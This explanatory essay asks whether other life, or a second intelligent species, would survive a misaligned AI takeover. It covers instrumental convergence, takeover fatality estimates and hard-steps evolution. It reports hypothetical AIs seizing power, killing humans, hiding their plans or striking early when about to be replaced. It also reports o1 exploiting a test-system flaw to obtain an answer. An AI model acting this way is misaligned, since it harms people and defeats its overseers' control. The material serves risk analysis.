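Physics determines whether a paperclip maximiser would gain more resources from Earth than it spent acquiring them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use estimates from Freitas, who studied self-replicating machines. A square meter of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. The biomass therefore holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. The table compares this with some larger quantities, all rounded.

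| Quantity | Size | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use today | 2 × 10¹³ watts | |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts | 6,000 times human energy use |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | |
| Chemical energy in all life on land | 1.5 × 10²² joules | About 25 years of human energy use |
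| Energy needed to pull Earth apart | 2.2 to 2.5 × 10³² joules | About a week of the Sun's output |

As fuel, then, life would be useful to an AI that was just getting started but almost worthless to one that had harnessed the Sun, which gives off as much energy in 40 millionths of a second as burning all life would release. Human bodies would be an even poorer source of paperclips. A person contains about 4 grams of iron, so all of humanity would yield some 33,000 tons, which the world's steelworks now produce in less than ten minutes. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The atoms in the ground and the energy in sunlight would be far more useful to it than human bodies.

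Pulling Earth apart means lifting all its material out of its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density with mass *M* and radius *R*, this takes 3*GM*²/5*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant, or 2.2 × 10³² joules for Earth. Earth's dense core raises the true figure to about 2.5 × 10³². The Sun emits that much energy in seven or eight days, but an AI would need collectors around most of the Sun to capture it that quickly. Using only the sunlight that falls on Earth, pulling the planet apart would take more than 40 million years.

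Waste heat from industry could kill the biosphere long before then. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people now use (see the table), so waste heat would equal absorbed sunlight after energy use had doubled 12 or 13 times. That would take about 440 years if energy use grew by 2 percent a year, but about 13 years if factories copied themselves once a year.

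To shed twice as much heat, a planet must radiate at an absolute temperature 19 percent higher (a factor of the fourth root of two). For Earth this means 48°C of warming, from a surface average of about 15°C to more than 60°C. The actual warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. A very moist atmosphere can radiate only about 300 watts per square meter, and Earth would need to shed about 480. It would pass the limit after 10 or 11 doublings, and the oceans would then keep evaporating for as long as the machines ran. An AI's industry could therefore come close to boiling the oceans, which no asteroid with a realistic chance of hitting Earth could do.

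The calculation applies to energy from nuclear reactors, or from sunlight collected in space and sent down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the light they capture would have warmed the ground anyway. But they could never supply more than the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that Earth absorbs, and to come close they would have to cover the land and sea. Plants would then die from lack of light rather than from heat, after about the same number of doublings.

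All of this concerns life at the surface. Microbes deep in the crust might last much longer, perhaps until the AI wanted the rock.

### Is space big enough to leave Earth alone?

Earth receives little of the Sun's energy, but an AI could still gain by using the planet's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point in reply to a view they attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would simply leave humanity alone. They argue that the AI can use both the asteroids and the Earth, and would skip Earth only if taking its resources used up more than it gained. People already extract Earth's resources at a net gain with much cruder tools.

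Yudkowsky gave the same reply in 2024. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, giving up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who then had about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily give any particular stranger $77, but he doesn't, because he has no reason to. Likewise, an AI that could easily spare Earth's sunlight would still need a reason to do so.

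Readers pointed out that Arnault has to refuse because billions of people could ask him for the same $77, whereas there is only one Earth. Others answered that an AI could use a tiny share of its resources in many ways, and that sparing Earth stands out only to someone who already cares about it. This seems right for a pure paperclip maximiser, since giving up even that little sunlight would mean fewer paperclips. It is less persuasive for an AI with mixed goals. If sparing Earth takes so small a share of its resources, a very slight preference for living things would be enough for the AI to do it. How much of nature would survive depends partly on how likely the AI is to have such a preference rather than be indifferent, and the size of space has no bearing on that.

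The $77 comparison also understates what the AI would give up. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted metal and rock would give up far more than 4.5 parts in 10 billion by sparing it. An AI that starts on Earth also has all its resources there at first. It could spare the planet with little sacrifice only after building an industry in space, and by then the factories that launched that industry might already have overheated the surface.

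Contrary to some versions of the argument, blocking the sunlight would not necessarily freeze the Earth. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth would have to shed waste heat, and if they radiated it in all directions, Earth might receive about as much energy as before. But that energy would arrive as infrared, which plants cannot live on.

Trade could protect humans while an AI was still weak, though it would do little for wild animals, which have nothing to sell. Some people hope trade would protect humanity because economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from it even if one produces everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky answered that this does not guarantee the weaker side's survival, since horses were still sent to the glue factory once cars could do their work. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades with a region's inhabitants only while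 this brings in more than taking the region would.

### Goals that can be met, and goals about how to act

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk, has objected that an AI's goals might be bounded, so that the AI can finish them, or might be partly about process, so that they cover how the AI acts as well as what results. An AI with the second kind of goal might aim to make paperclips without taking anything that belongs to others.

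Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives an example of a bounded goal: an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or taking you apart for your atoms would be irrational for this AI because it would delay the milk.

A bounded goal is less safe if the AI maximises the probability of having met it. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips can always become slightly more certain by counting them again with better instruments. But each recount adds less certainty than the one before, and a deadline or a small penalty for using energy would stop the recounting. An AI that satisfices, or settles for a good-enough result, might also build a maximiser to get it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this "a surefire way" to satisfice. It may well be, but there would usually be easier ways to do a simple task such as fetching milk.

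Yudkowsky replies that if a company built an AI that lived on one solar panel and bothered nobody, it would consider the product a failure and build a more ambitious one. He pointed to a 2024 hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. OpenAI's model o1 found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. Training on hard problems clearly rewards this kind of persistence. But o1's task had an end point, so the episode is only weak evidence that training produces goals without one.

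Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, distinguishes agents that are easy to please, for which most outcomes are nearly perfect, from agents that are hard to please. He argues that most agents have reason to seek great power unless they expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. An AI that has almost met a bounded goal has little to gain from taking over a planet. A paperclip maximiser has much more to gain, because it is about as hard to please as an agent can be.

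One reply to goals about process comes from Omohundro's 2008 talk. He considered an AI designed to feel revulsion at changing its own code, and predicted that it would work around the revulsion, for instance by building another machine to run the modified code. His argument holds only if the aversion is narrow. An AI that did not want anyone to seize the land by any means would also object to a proxy seizing it.

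Tarsney accepts that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it even when it would serve the agent's other goals. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so the two should roughly cancel out and power would still be generally useful. The assumption of ignorance is the weak point, because developers do not choose goals at random and they deliberately train against some kinds of behavior. Tarsney himself says that real systems may turn out to have values that make them predictably averse to seeking power.

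The argument also assumes that the goal lasts, since an AI that lost interest in paperclips would stop making them. Bostrom and Omohundro expected an AI to protect its goals because changing them would mean fewer paperclips. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an AI to protect its goals. Gallow doubts most of the supposed drives, but finds that an AI with random desires would in many decisions be more likely to keep them than to change them, because its future self would then act on its current desires, which usually suits it better. In any case, the goal would need to last only 13 years if the AI's factories doubled every year.

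### Does almost every goal lead to taking over?

Gallow mainly disputes the claim that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to consume the planet. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would be rational for her. He finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to keep her desires and to prefer choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources or surviving.

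The preference for later choices can lead Sia away from power. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she will often prefer it. Killing off humanity might also leave Sia with fewer choices, because other people keep forcing decisions on her. Even a choice that is more likely than some alternatives may still be very unlikely.

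Tarsney, writing partly in reply to Gallow, counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles among them. On several precise versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, and usually more likely. But many positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others equally prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Predicting which position a random agent would choose therefore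 requires knowing more about how agents get their goals.

The difficulty disappears as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Whatever such an agent wants, absolute power is at least as good for it as any other position. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and may predict little about agents with many rivals. The paperclip argument assumes an agent of the first kind, so it depends more on the AI's power than its usual presentation suggests.

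Thorstad finds this kind of result unsatisfying. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that others tend to treat as one: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors.

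Thorstad applies the same caution to the best-known mathematical results in this area, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favor keeping options open, and inferred that most agents would avoid being shut down, since shutdown leaves only one option. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most ways of assigning rewards favor entering it. So either we could neutralize dangerous AIs by offering them such a network, or counting options is a poor guide to what they would do.

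Thorstad also doubts that real systems would be misaligned badly enough. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that current models do not take instructions purely literally, but it is weak evidence about how a far more powerful system would act. A model can describe the right choice without being disposed to make it, and Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would have reason to hide its plan.

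Tarsney thinks a 50 percent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about, so the skeptics would have to show that such a system is unlikely, not just that nobody has proved it likely. But neither side's results settle whether such a system would cause sterilizing extinction. An AI could take permanent control of humanity with data centers, weapons and influence over governments, without needing to clear any forests. It would consume the planet as well only if it kept seeking more matter and energy after nothing could threaten it, as a paperclip maximiser does by definition.

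## Could other life survive an AI that killed every human?

An AI takeover ends in sterilizing extinction only if a misaligned AI takes power, every human dies as a result, and the rest of the biosphere dies too. The chance of all this is a product of three probabilities:

P(takeover) × P(every human dies, given a takeover) × P(the biosphere dies, given that every human has died)

Published estimates often combine takeover with extinction and leave out other species. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports that 59 attendees at a February 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 percent to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent. In *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), about 80 percent of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment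 as doom, so two people who give the same "probability of doom" may mean different outcomes.

### What a takeover would do to people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all the power that civilization on Earth has. He guesses that such a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25 percent chance that every human would be dead within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In a comment on the survey, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at 35 percent and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 9 percent chance that a takeover happens in that decade and leads to human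 extinction.

Most of Greenblatt's 25 percent comes from industrial expansion, which he gives a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. In this scenario, AI-run factories would boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart, and people would die as a by-product. He adds 4 percent for AIs that want people dead, or want to change them in ways that amount to death. If industrial expansion does not kill everyone, he gives a 5 percent chance that the takeover itself does, because killing people could help an AI win or keep power. The total is about 23 percent, which he rounds up.

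The figure for industry is no higher because Greenblatt thinks an AI would give up very little by sparing people. It could build shelters, move everyone into them and continue expanding. He expects this to delay its expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because several AIs were racing each other and none could risk the delay. That leaves a 68 percent chance that slight motives protect people from industry. The possibility of stronger motives or slower growth raises that chance somewhat.

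Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would develop goals at odds with human survival and would easily win the resulting conflict. In the book's online supplement, on the page *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they repeat Yudkowsky's point that an AI would need a reason to make even a tiny sacrifice to preserve humans. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that extinction is a significant risk, but he doubts that it is almost certain, partly because developers might design superintelligent AI to be humble and cautious.

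John Clark Levin (2026) expects either few deaths or near-total extinction. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and that an AI strong enough to beat them would probably kill the survivors. Without assuming an AI takeover, he gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent of people. If AI does take over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

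### The odds for nature

None of these figures covers other species. In an EA Forum post called *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?*, plex (2024), who works on the introductory website AISafety.info, argues that after a takeover the AI would still be there, using the sunlight and matter that forests need. People carry over the comforting thought that forests will reclaim the cities from nuclear war and climate change. Nothing would stop the forests from doing so after a nuclear war, because no AI would be competing with them.

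Greenblatt commented that literal extinction was unlikely even after a takeover, and that any surviving humans could protect some nature. In reply, plex pointed out that this was a different question, because the post assumed that the AI had already killed everyone. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted that assumption but thought the death of nature was plausible rather than obvious. An AI might have learned to value conservation, as many people do, and one planet would be a tiny part of what it could expect to own.

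Plex then estimated a less than 0.1 percent chance that nature would survive an AI that kills every human. Cotton-Barratt guessed about 1 percent. He added that his figure partly reflected doubts about his own reasoning, and that he wasn't confident plex's was too small. Their estimates differ at least tenfold, but plex and Cotton-Barratt both expect nature to die.

Cotton-Barratt was much more hopeful about cases in which an AI wipes out most people. He put the chance that nature would survive in those cases at tens of percentage points, mainly because the AI would usually have kept a small number of humans alive. He suspected that many people imagine such cases when they talk about extinction from AI.

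Suppose that 25 percent of AI takeovers kill everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, and that nature survives 1 percent of those takeovers and only 10 percent of the rest. Nature then survives alongside some humans in 7.5 percent of all takeovers, and without them in 0.25 percent. On these numbers, some people also survive in 30 out of every 31 takeovers that nature survives.

Other life might die out even if some humans survived. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very weak motive to spare humans might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as computer simulations. He thinks sparing the Earth itself would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. That is a small sacrifice, but sheltering people would require an even smaller one, so an AI that cared only slightly might save the people and let nearly everything else die.

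### Why an AI might spare anything

An AI might care a little about living things, or about what they want. Greenblatt argues that people do, and that even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something need not mean giving it any resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. If sparing the Earth meant giving up a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, that could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that preferred the galaxy to life on Earth would take it.

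Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of concern that would lead an AI to set aside a small share of its resources, however large they grow. An AI could have either kind, and the exchange gives little reason to think that training would reliably produce the kind he meant. Greenblatt later estimated about a 35 percent chance that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive.

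Conservation, Cotton-Barratt's example, might be a fairly simple goal for an AI to pick up. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI with this goal would leave things as they are. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement, they note that even conservation-minded people might remove deadly mosquitoes and painful parasites from nature if they could, and an AI might keep a similarly edited version of humanity. This is a serious worry for people who want to run their own lives, but since a forest without parasites is still alive, it matters less for the survival of the biosphere.

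Trade could also give an AI a reason to spare life. Aliens that it met later might offer something in exchange for living humans. Some writers also take acausal trade seriously, in which two parties never communicate but each works out what the other would do and acts on it. An AI might spare people because it expected civilizations elsewhere to predict its choice and do something it wanted in return. Greenblatt gives a 75 percent chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI cares about such reasoning and nobody offers more for a different outcome. A reader of the Redwood version put the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Trading partners might also accept stored brain scans instead of living people, or genomes instead of other living species.

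### When the reasons come apart

Most of these motives would protect people as well as nature. An AI that cared slightly about living things would probably care about humans, who feature so heavily in its training data, and once it was secure, sheltering them would take fewer resources than keeping the oceans cool. If every human is dead, the most likely explanation is that the AI had no such motive, in which case nothing protects nature either. So Greenblatt can be fairly hopeful about people without contradicting plex, who gives nature almost no chance after human extinction.

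But sparing people would be much riskier for the AI during the takeover, when they could still fight back or build a rival AI. Greenblatt himself says that a very small motive to keep people alive would do little to reduce deaths at this stage. An AI could therefore kill everyone to protect itself and then spare nature because doing so would take few resources. The table shows the probable result of each motive if the AI had no other reason to spare or kill anything.

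| Motive or pressure | What happens to people | What happens to other life |
|---|---|---|
| Slight concern for living things | They live, unless they threaten the AI | It survives if the AI accepts a longer delay |
| Respect for what people want | They live | It survives if people want it enough |
| Conservation | They may die as a threat to other species | It survives, perhaps in an edited form |
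| Trade with buyers who value humans | They live, or the AI stores scans of them | It dies unless someone pays for it too |
| Fear of human resistance | They die | It dies later if the AI's industry keeps growing |
| An industrial race between AIs | They die | It dies |

Greenblatt's figures give a rough idea of how often human extinction might leave nature a chance of surviving. About 8 of his 23 percentage points come from the takeover itself or from hostility to people, so something other than industry kills the last humans in about a third of his extinction cases. If nature could survive only in those cases, it would have to survive in about 3 percent of them to reach Cotton-Barratt's 1 percent overall. For Plex's figure to be right, it would have to survive in fewer than 0.3 percent of them. That seems overconfident when so little is known about what such an AI would want. An estimate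 of 1 percent is easier to defend, and a few percent would not be unreasonable.

### An AI that only wants people out of the way

An AI that killed people only because they were a threat could still overheat the planet with its factories, even if it had no use for forests or whales. Other life would survive only if the AI cared about it or could meet its goal without covering the Earth in industry.

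A few imaginable goals would make an AI favor other life over people. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI might "save the ecosystem" in a way that killed all humans. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that counts nearly every life form as a person, equal to any other, and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. They offer this to illustrate how strange an AI's way of caring might be, not as a prediction.

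Whether other life survives also depends on how the last people die. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, another AISafety.info article, discusses people in remote and harsh places who might survive a nuclear or biological attack. An AI might not hunt them down, but they would still face the side effects of its growing industry. If heat from that industry kills them, it also kills most other life at the surface. Other life therefore has a better chance if a weapon kills everyone directly, but that would be hard to do. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND Corporation researchers found that AI could cause human extinction, though only with extreme difficulty, and that pandemics were a more plausible route than nuclear war or climate change.

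### An AI that could not keep itself running

An AI might also kill everyone and then break down, leaving the planet to other species. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has proposed a milestone that separates this case from a lasting takeover. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026), she describes self-sufficient AI as systems with the mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep increasing their numbers without human labor. If a plague killed all humans, such systems could maintain and repair themselves, but less developed ones would fail as parts wore out and power stations stopped.

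In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks this milestone is plausibly five to ten years away. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her, suggested that it could take 50 years or longer, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*. Until then, an AI with long-term goals would have a strong reason to keep people alive.

An AI might strike too early anyway. Levin doubts that a rogue AI would calculate calmly, because when current models defy people they have often lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona. He imagines a future system that tries to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. A more rational AI might also take that risk if it expected a rival to strike first, or if its developers were about to replace it. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes worried that an AI could start a nuclear war once it had just enough robots and factories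 to rebuild. If it misjudged what it needed, its industry would collapse.

But an AI with so few machines would also struggle to reach every human settlement, so some people would probably survive. The AI would cause human-only extinction only if it had a weapon thorough enough to kill everyone and then failed before its industry did much damage.

### People who use AI to kill people

People could cause human-only extinction by misusing AI, without any AI takeover. A group might use AI to design a pathogen that infects only humans, and plex names extreme misuse as one of the few ways that nature might outlast us. The direct effect on other species would be the same as in any other engineered pandemic limited to humans.

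A misaligned AI might use a similar weapon. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrative scenario, in which a superintelligence releases a seemingly mild virus that causes cancers, so that people turn to the AI for cures. Such a virus need not harm other species. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger to those species comes from what the AI does afterwards, such as boiling off the oceans to cool its computers.

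The aftermath of an AI-assisted plague would therefore depend on whether self-sufficient AI already existed. Without it, the machines would stop and forests could spread into the cities. But if self-sufficient systems survived, they could keep opening mines and building factories across a living planet, even though none of them had ever tried to take it over.

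## Would intelligent life evolve again if only humans died out?

If every human died and other life survived, a second civilization could appear only while Earth remained fit for complex life. The Sun brightens as it ages, by about 9 percent over the next billion years, and will eventually make the planet too hot for plants and animals.

### How much time is left

Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, including Harling, tend to say that Earth will remain habitable for another 500 to 600 million years. Most scientific estimates are now longer.

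The weathering of silicate rocks removes carbon dioxide from the air. Rain dissolves the gas and reacts with the rocks, rivers carry the products to the sea, and the carbon ends up in minerals on the seabed until volcanoes return it to the air. Weathering speeds up in a warmer climate, so a brighter Sun should draw more carbon dioxide out of the air, which limits the warming but starves plants.

In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield calculated that plants had 100 million years left, assuming that photosynthesis would fail once carbon dioxide fell below 150 parts per million (it is now above 400). In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the estimate to 900 million years by including plants such as corn and sugar cane, which can survive on about 10 parts per million. Most later estimates are between 500 million and 1.3 billion years.

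Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that weathering depends much less on temperature than most of those models assumed. In the older models, the weathering rate typically grew 2.7-fold for every 14°C of warming. Recent data suggest that the same increase takes 30 to 40°C, so carbon dioxide would fall more slowly. Plants also speed up weathering by releasing carbon dioxide into the soil, and this effect would weaken as they declined. With the values Graham and colleagues prefer, carbon dioxide stops falling after about 1.1 billion years and then rises for a while.

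They also changed the limits for plant survival, setting the minimum carbon dioxide level at 2.9 parts per million and raising the maximum temperature from 50°C to 65°C. The evidence for 65°C is a grass from geothermal areas whose roots can tolerate that heat for ten hours a day, but only when the grass hosts a fungus that is itself infected with a virus. On these assumptions, land plants survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years and then die from heat.

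Two later studies broadly support a longer future. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added weathering on the ocean floor and found that a future of more than a billion years remained very likely. When they let volcanic activity vary as much as it has over the past billion years, they could conclude only that the chance of an end within a billion years was less than 50 percent.

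Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model, which warms less under a brighter Sun than simpler models do. They estimate that plants have another 1.35 to 1.84 billion years if weathering keeps the temperature steady by removing carbon dioxide until plants starve, and 1.68 to 1.87 billion years if carbon dioxide stays constant and plants overheat. But they note that in another three-dimensional model, a runaway greenhouse effect begins after 1.1 billion years.

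Oxygen could run out sooner. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran a model of Earth's chemistry about 400,000 times from 600 million years ago to the present. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with roughly today's air, temperature and seawater, and continued those into the future. Oxygen stayed above 1 percent of today's level for another 1.08 billion years on average, give or take 140 million. It then collapsed to less than a millionth of today's level, mainly because heat and a shortage of carbon dioxide cut photosynthesis. Ozaki and Reinhard assumed that weathering responds strongly to temperature, so oxygen might last longer if Graham and colleagues are right.

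| Estimate | Years left | What ends the period |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield | 100 million | Too little carbon dioxide for most plants |
| Caldeira and Kasting | 900 million | Too little carbon dioxide for the hardiest plants in their model |
| Ozaki and Reinhard | 1.08 billion | Loss of oxygen |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf | 1.35 to 1.87 billion | Too little carbon dioxide, or heat |
| Graham and colleagues | 1.6 to 1.86 billion | Heat |

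Animals with large brains would probably disappear before the last plants. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, if carbon dioxide stayed at today's level, the average surface temperature would reach 28°C in a billion years and 36°C in 1.5 billion, compared with 15°C today. Mammals and birds also need a lot of oxygen. About a billion years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time left for a second civilization to evolve, and *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) still uses that figure for the planet as a whole. The longest estimate, 1.86 billion years, is best treated as an optimistic upper limit.

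### The hard-steps model

A billion years is far longer than apes have existed, but it is only a fraction of the history of life. Intelligence appeared only after most of Earth's habitable period had passed, and the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this late appearance suggests intelligence was unlikely to evolve.

Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a strange coincidence. If it usually takes far longer than any planet has, most planets never produce it, and the few that do are likely to produce it late. Intelligent observers exist only on those few planets, so we should expect to have evolved late.

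Carter attributed the difficulty of evolving intelligent life to a small number of hard steps, evolutionary transitions so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares a hard step to rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose that a planet is habitable for a time τ and that intelligence requires *n* hard steps. Each step has a small and roughly constant chance of happening in any given million years. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, their dates are scattered like *n* darts thrown at random at a line of length τ. The last step has happened by time *t* only if all *n* darts land before *t*, so the probability of this is:

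P(arrival by *t*) = (*t*/τ)ⁿ

With *n* hard steps, intelligence arrives on average after *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period, which is halfway through for one step and 80 percent of the way through for four. On average, the steps are evenly spaced, and the time left after the last one is as long as the gap between steps. Dividing the time already used by the time left therefore gives an estimate of *n*.

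Earth has had liquid water for about 4.4 billion years. The table shows how the estimate changes with the time left.

| Years left | Share of habitable period already used | Estimated number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 88 percent | 7.3 |
| 1 billion | 81 percent | 4.4 |
| 1.86 billion | 70 percent | 2.4 |
| 5 billion | 47 percent | 0.9 |

Carter at first expected Earth to remain habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about another 5 billion years, and so proposed only one or two hard steps. By 2007 he accepted that about a billion years were left and raised the number to between four and eight. Graham and colleagues' longest estimate of the time left lowers the number to two or three.

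These estimates are loose because they come from a single planet. Even if 1.86 billion years remain, intelligence would arrive as early as it did on Earth about 17 percent of the time with five hard steps, and as late as it did about 30 percent of the time with only one. Fewer steps also wouldn't mean that intelligence is common, because a single step could be arbitrarily improbable, as Graham and colleagues point out.

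Which steps occurred also matters more here than how many there were. Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, looked for unusual transitions at roughly even intervals and suggest the origin of life (at least 3.7 billion years ago), oxygen-producing photosynthesis (about 2.7 billion), cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), complex multicellular life (0.8 billion) and humans. Human-only extinction would undo only the last of these.

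### Were the steps really hard?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest that there may have been no hard steps. The main evidence that the proposed steps were unlikely is that each seems to have happened only once, and the researchers give other explanations for that.

An evolutionary event may seem unique only because the evidence of other occurrences has been lost. More than a billion years ago, a cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium that became the ancestor of the structures plants use to capture sunlight. Biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they learned that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately done much the same thing some 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these had died out long ago, nobody would know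 that the event had happened twice.

Another explanation is that the first group to make a transition may stop others from making it. Established photosynthesizers, for example, could outcompete any newcomer whose chemistry did not yet work well. A successful group can also destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and photosynthesis later added large amounts of it.

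Mills and colleagues also attribute the late arrival of humans to changes in the planet rather than to luck. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and oxygen did not stay that high until about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived on Earth during the first 91 percent of its history, even if intelligence evolves easily.

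They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their argument removes much of the reason to believe in hard steps, but it doesn't show that every step was easy. It also assumes that oxygen was likely to rise once photosynthesis existed, which they think may be true but say is unknown.

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, asked what would happen if Earth's history started over. He treated the origin of life and the later evolution of intelligence as two random events with unknown rates, and used their dates to estimate the most plausible rates. He found odds of at least 3 to 1 that life typically starts quickly, and about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again.

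Odds of 3 to 2 are only slightly better than even. Kipping also assumed that Earth will stay habitable for only another 900 million years. If it stays habitable for longer, our arrival looks less late, and the odds move closer to even.

### Starting from apes

Kipping's rerun begins on a lifeless planet, but if only humans died out, animals, forests and oxygen would remain. In reply to Harling, Carl Shulman argued that surviving chimpanzees would be well placed to follow the same course as humans, and he gave intelligent life a relatively high chance of returning. If the other primates died too, more distant relatives might evolve intelligence instead.

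The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly 6 or 7 million years ago. Even if chimpanzees' descendants took ten times as long to build a civilization, they would use only a small part of the time left. The 66 million years that separate humans from the small mammals that outlived the dinosaurs would also fit easily within that time.

But the speed at which the human lineage changed is weak evidence that the change was easy, because an unlikely change can also happen quickly. Chimpanzees have been evolving for just as long since the two lineages split, and they do not farm or work metal. Natural selection has no general tendency to produce species that do, and most species do well without large brains.

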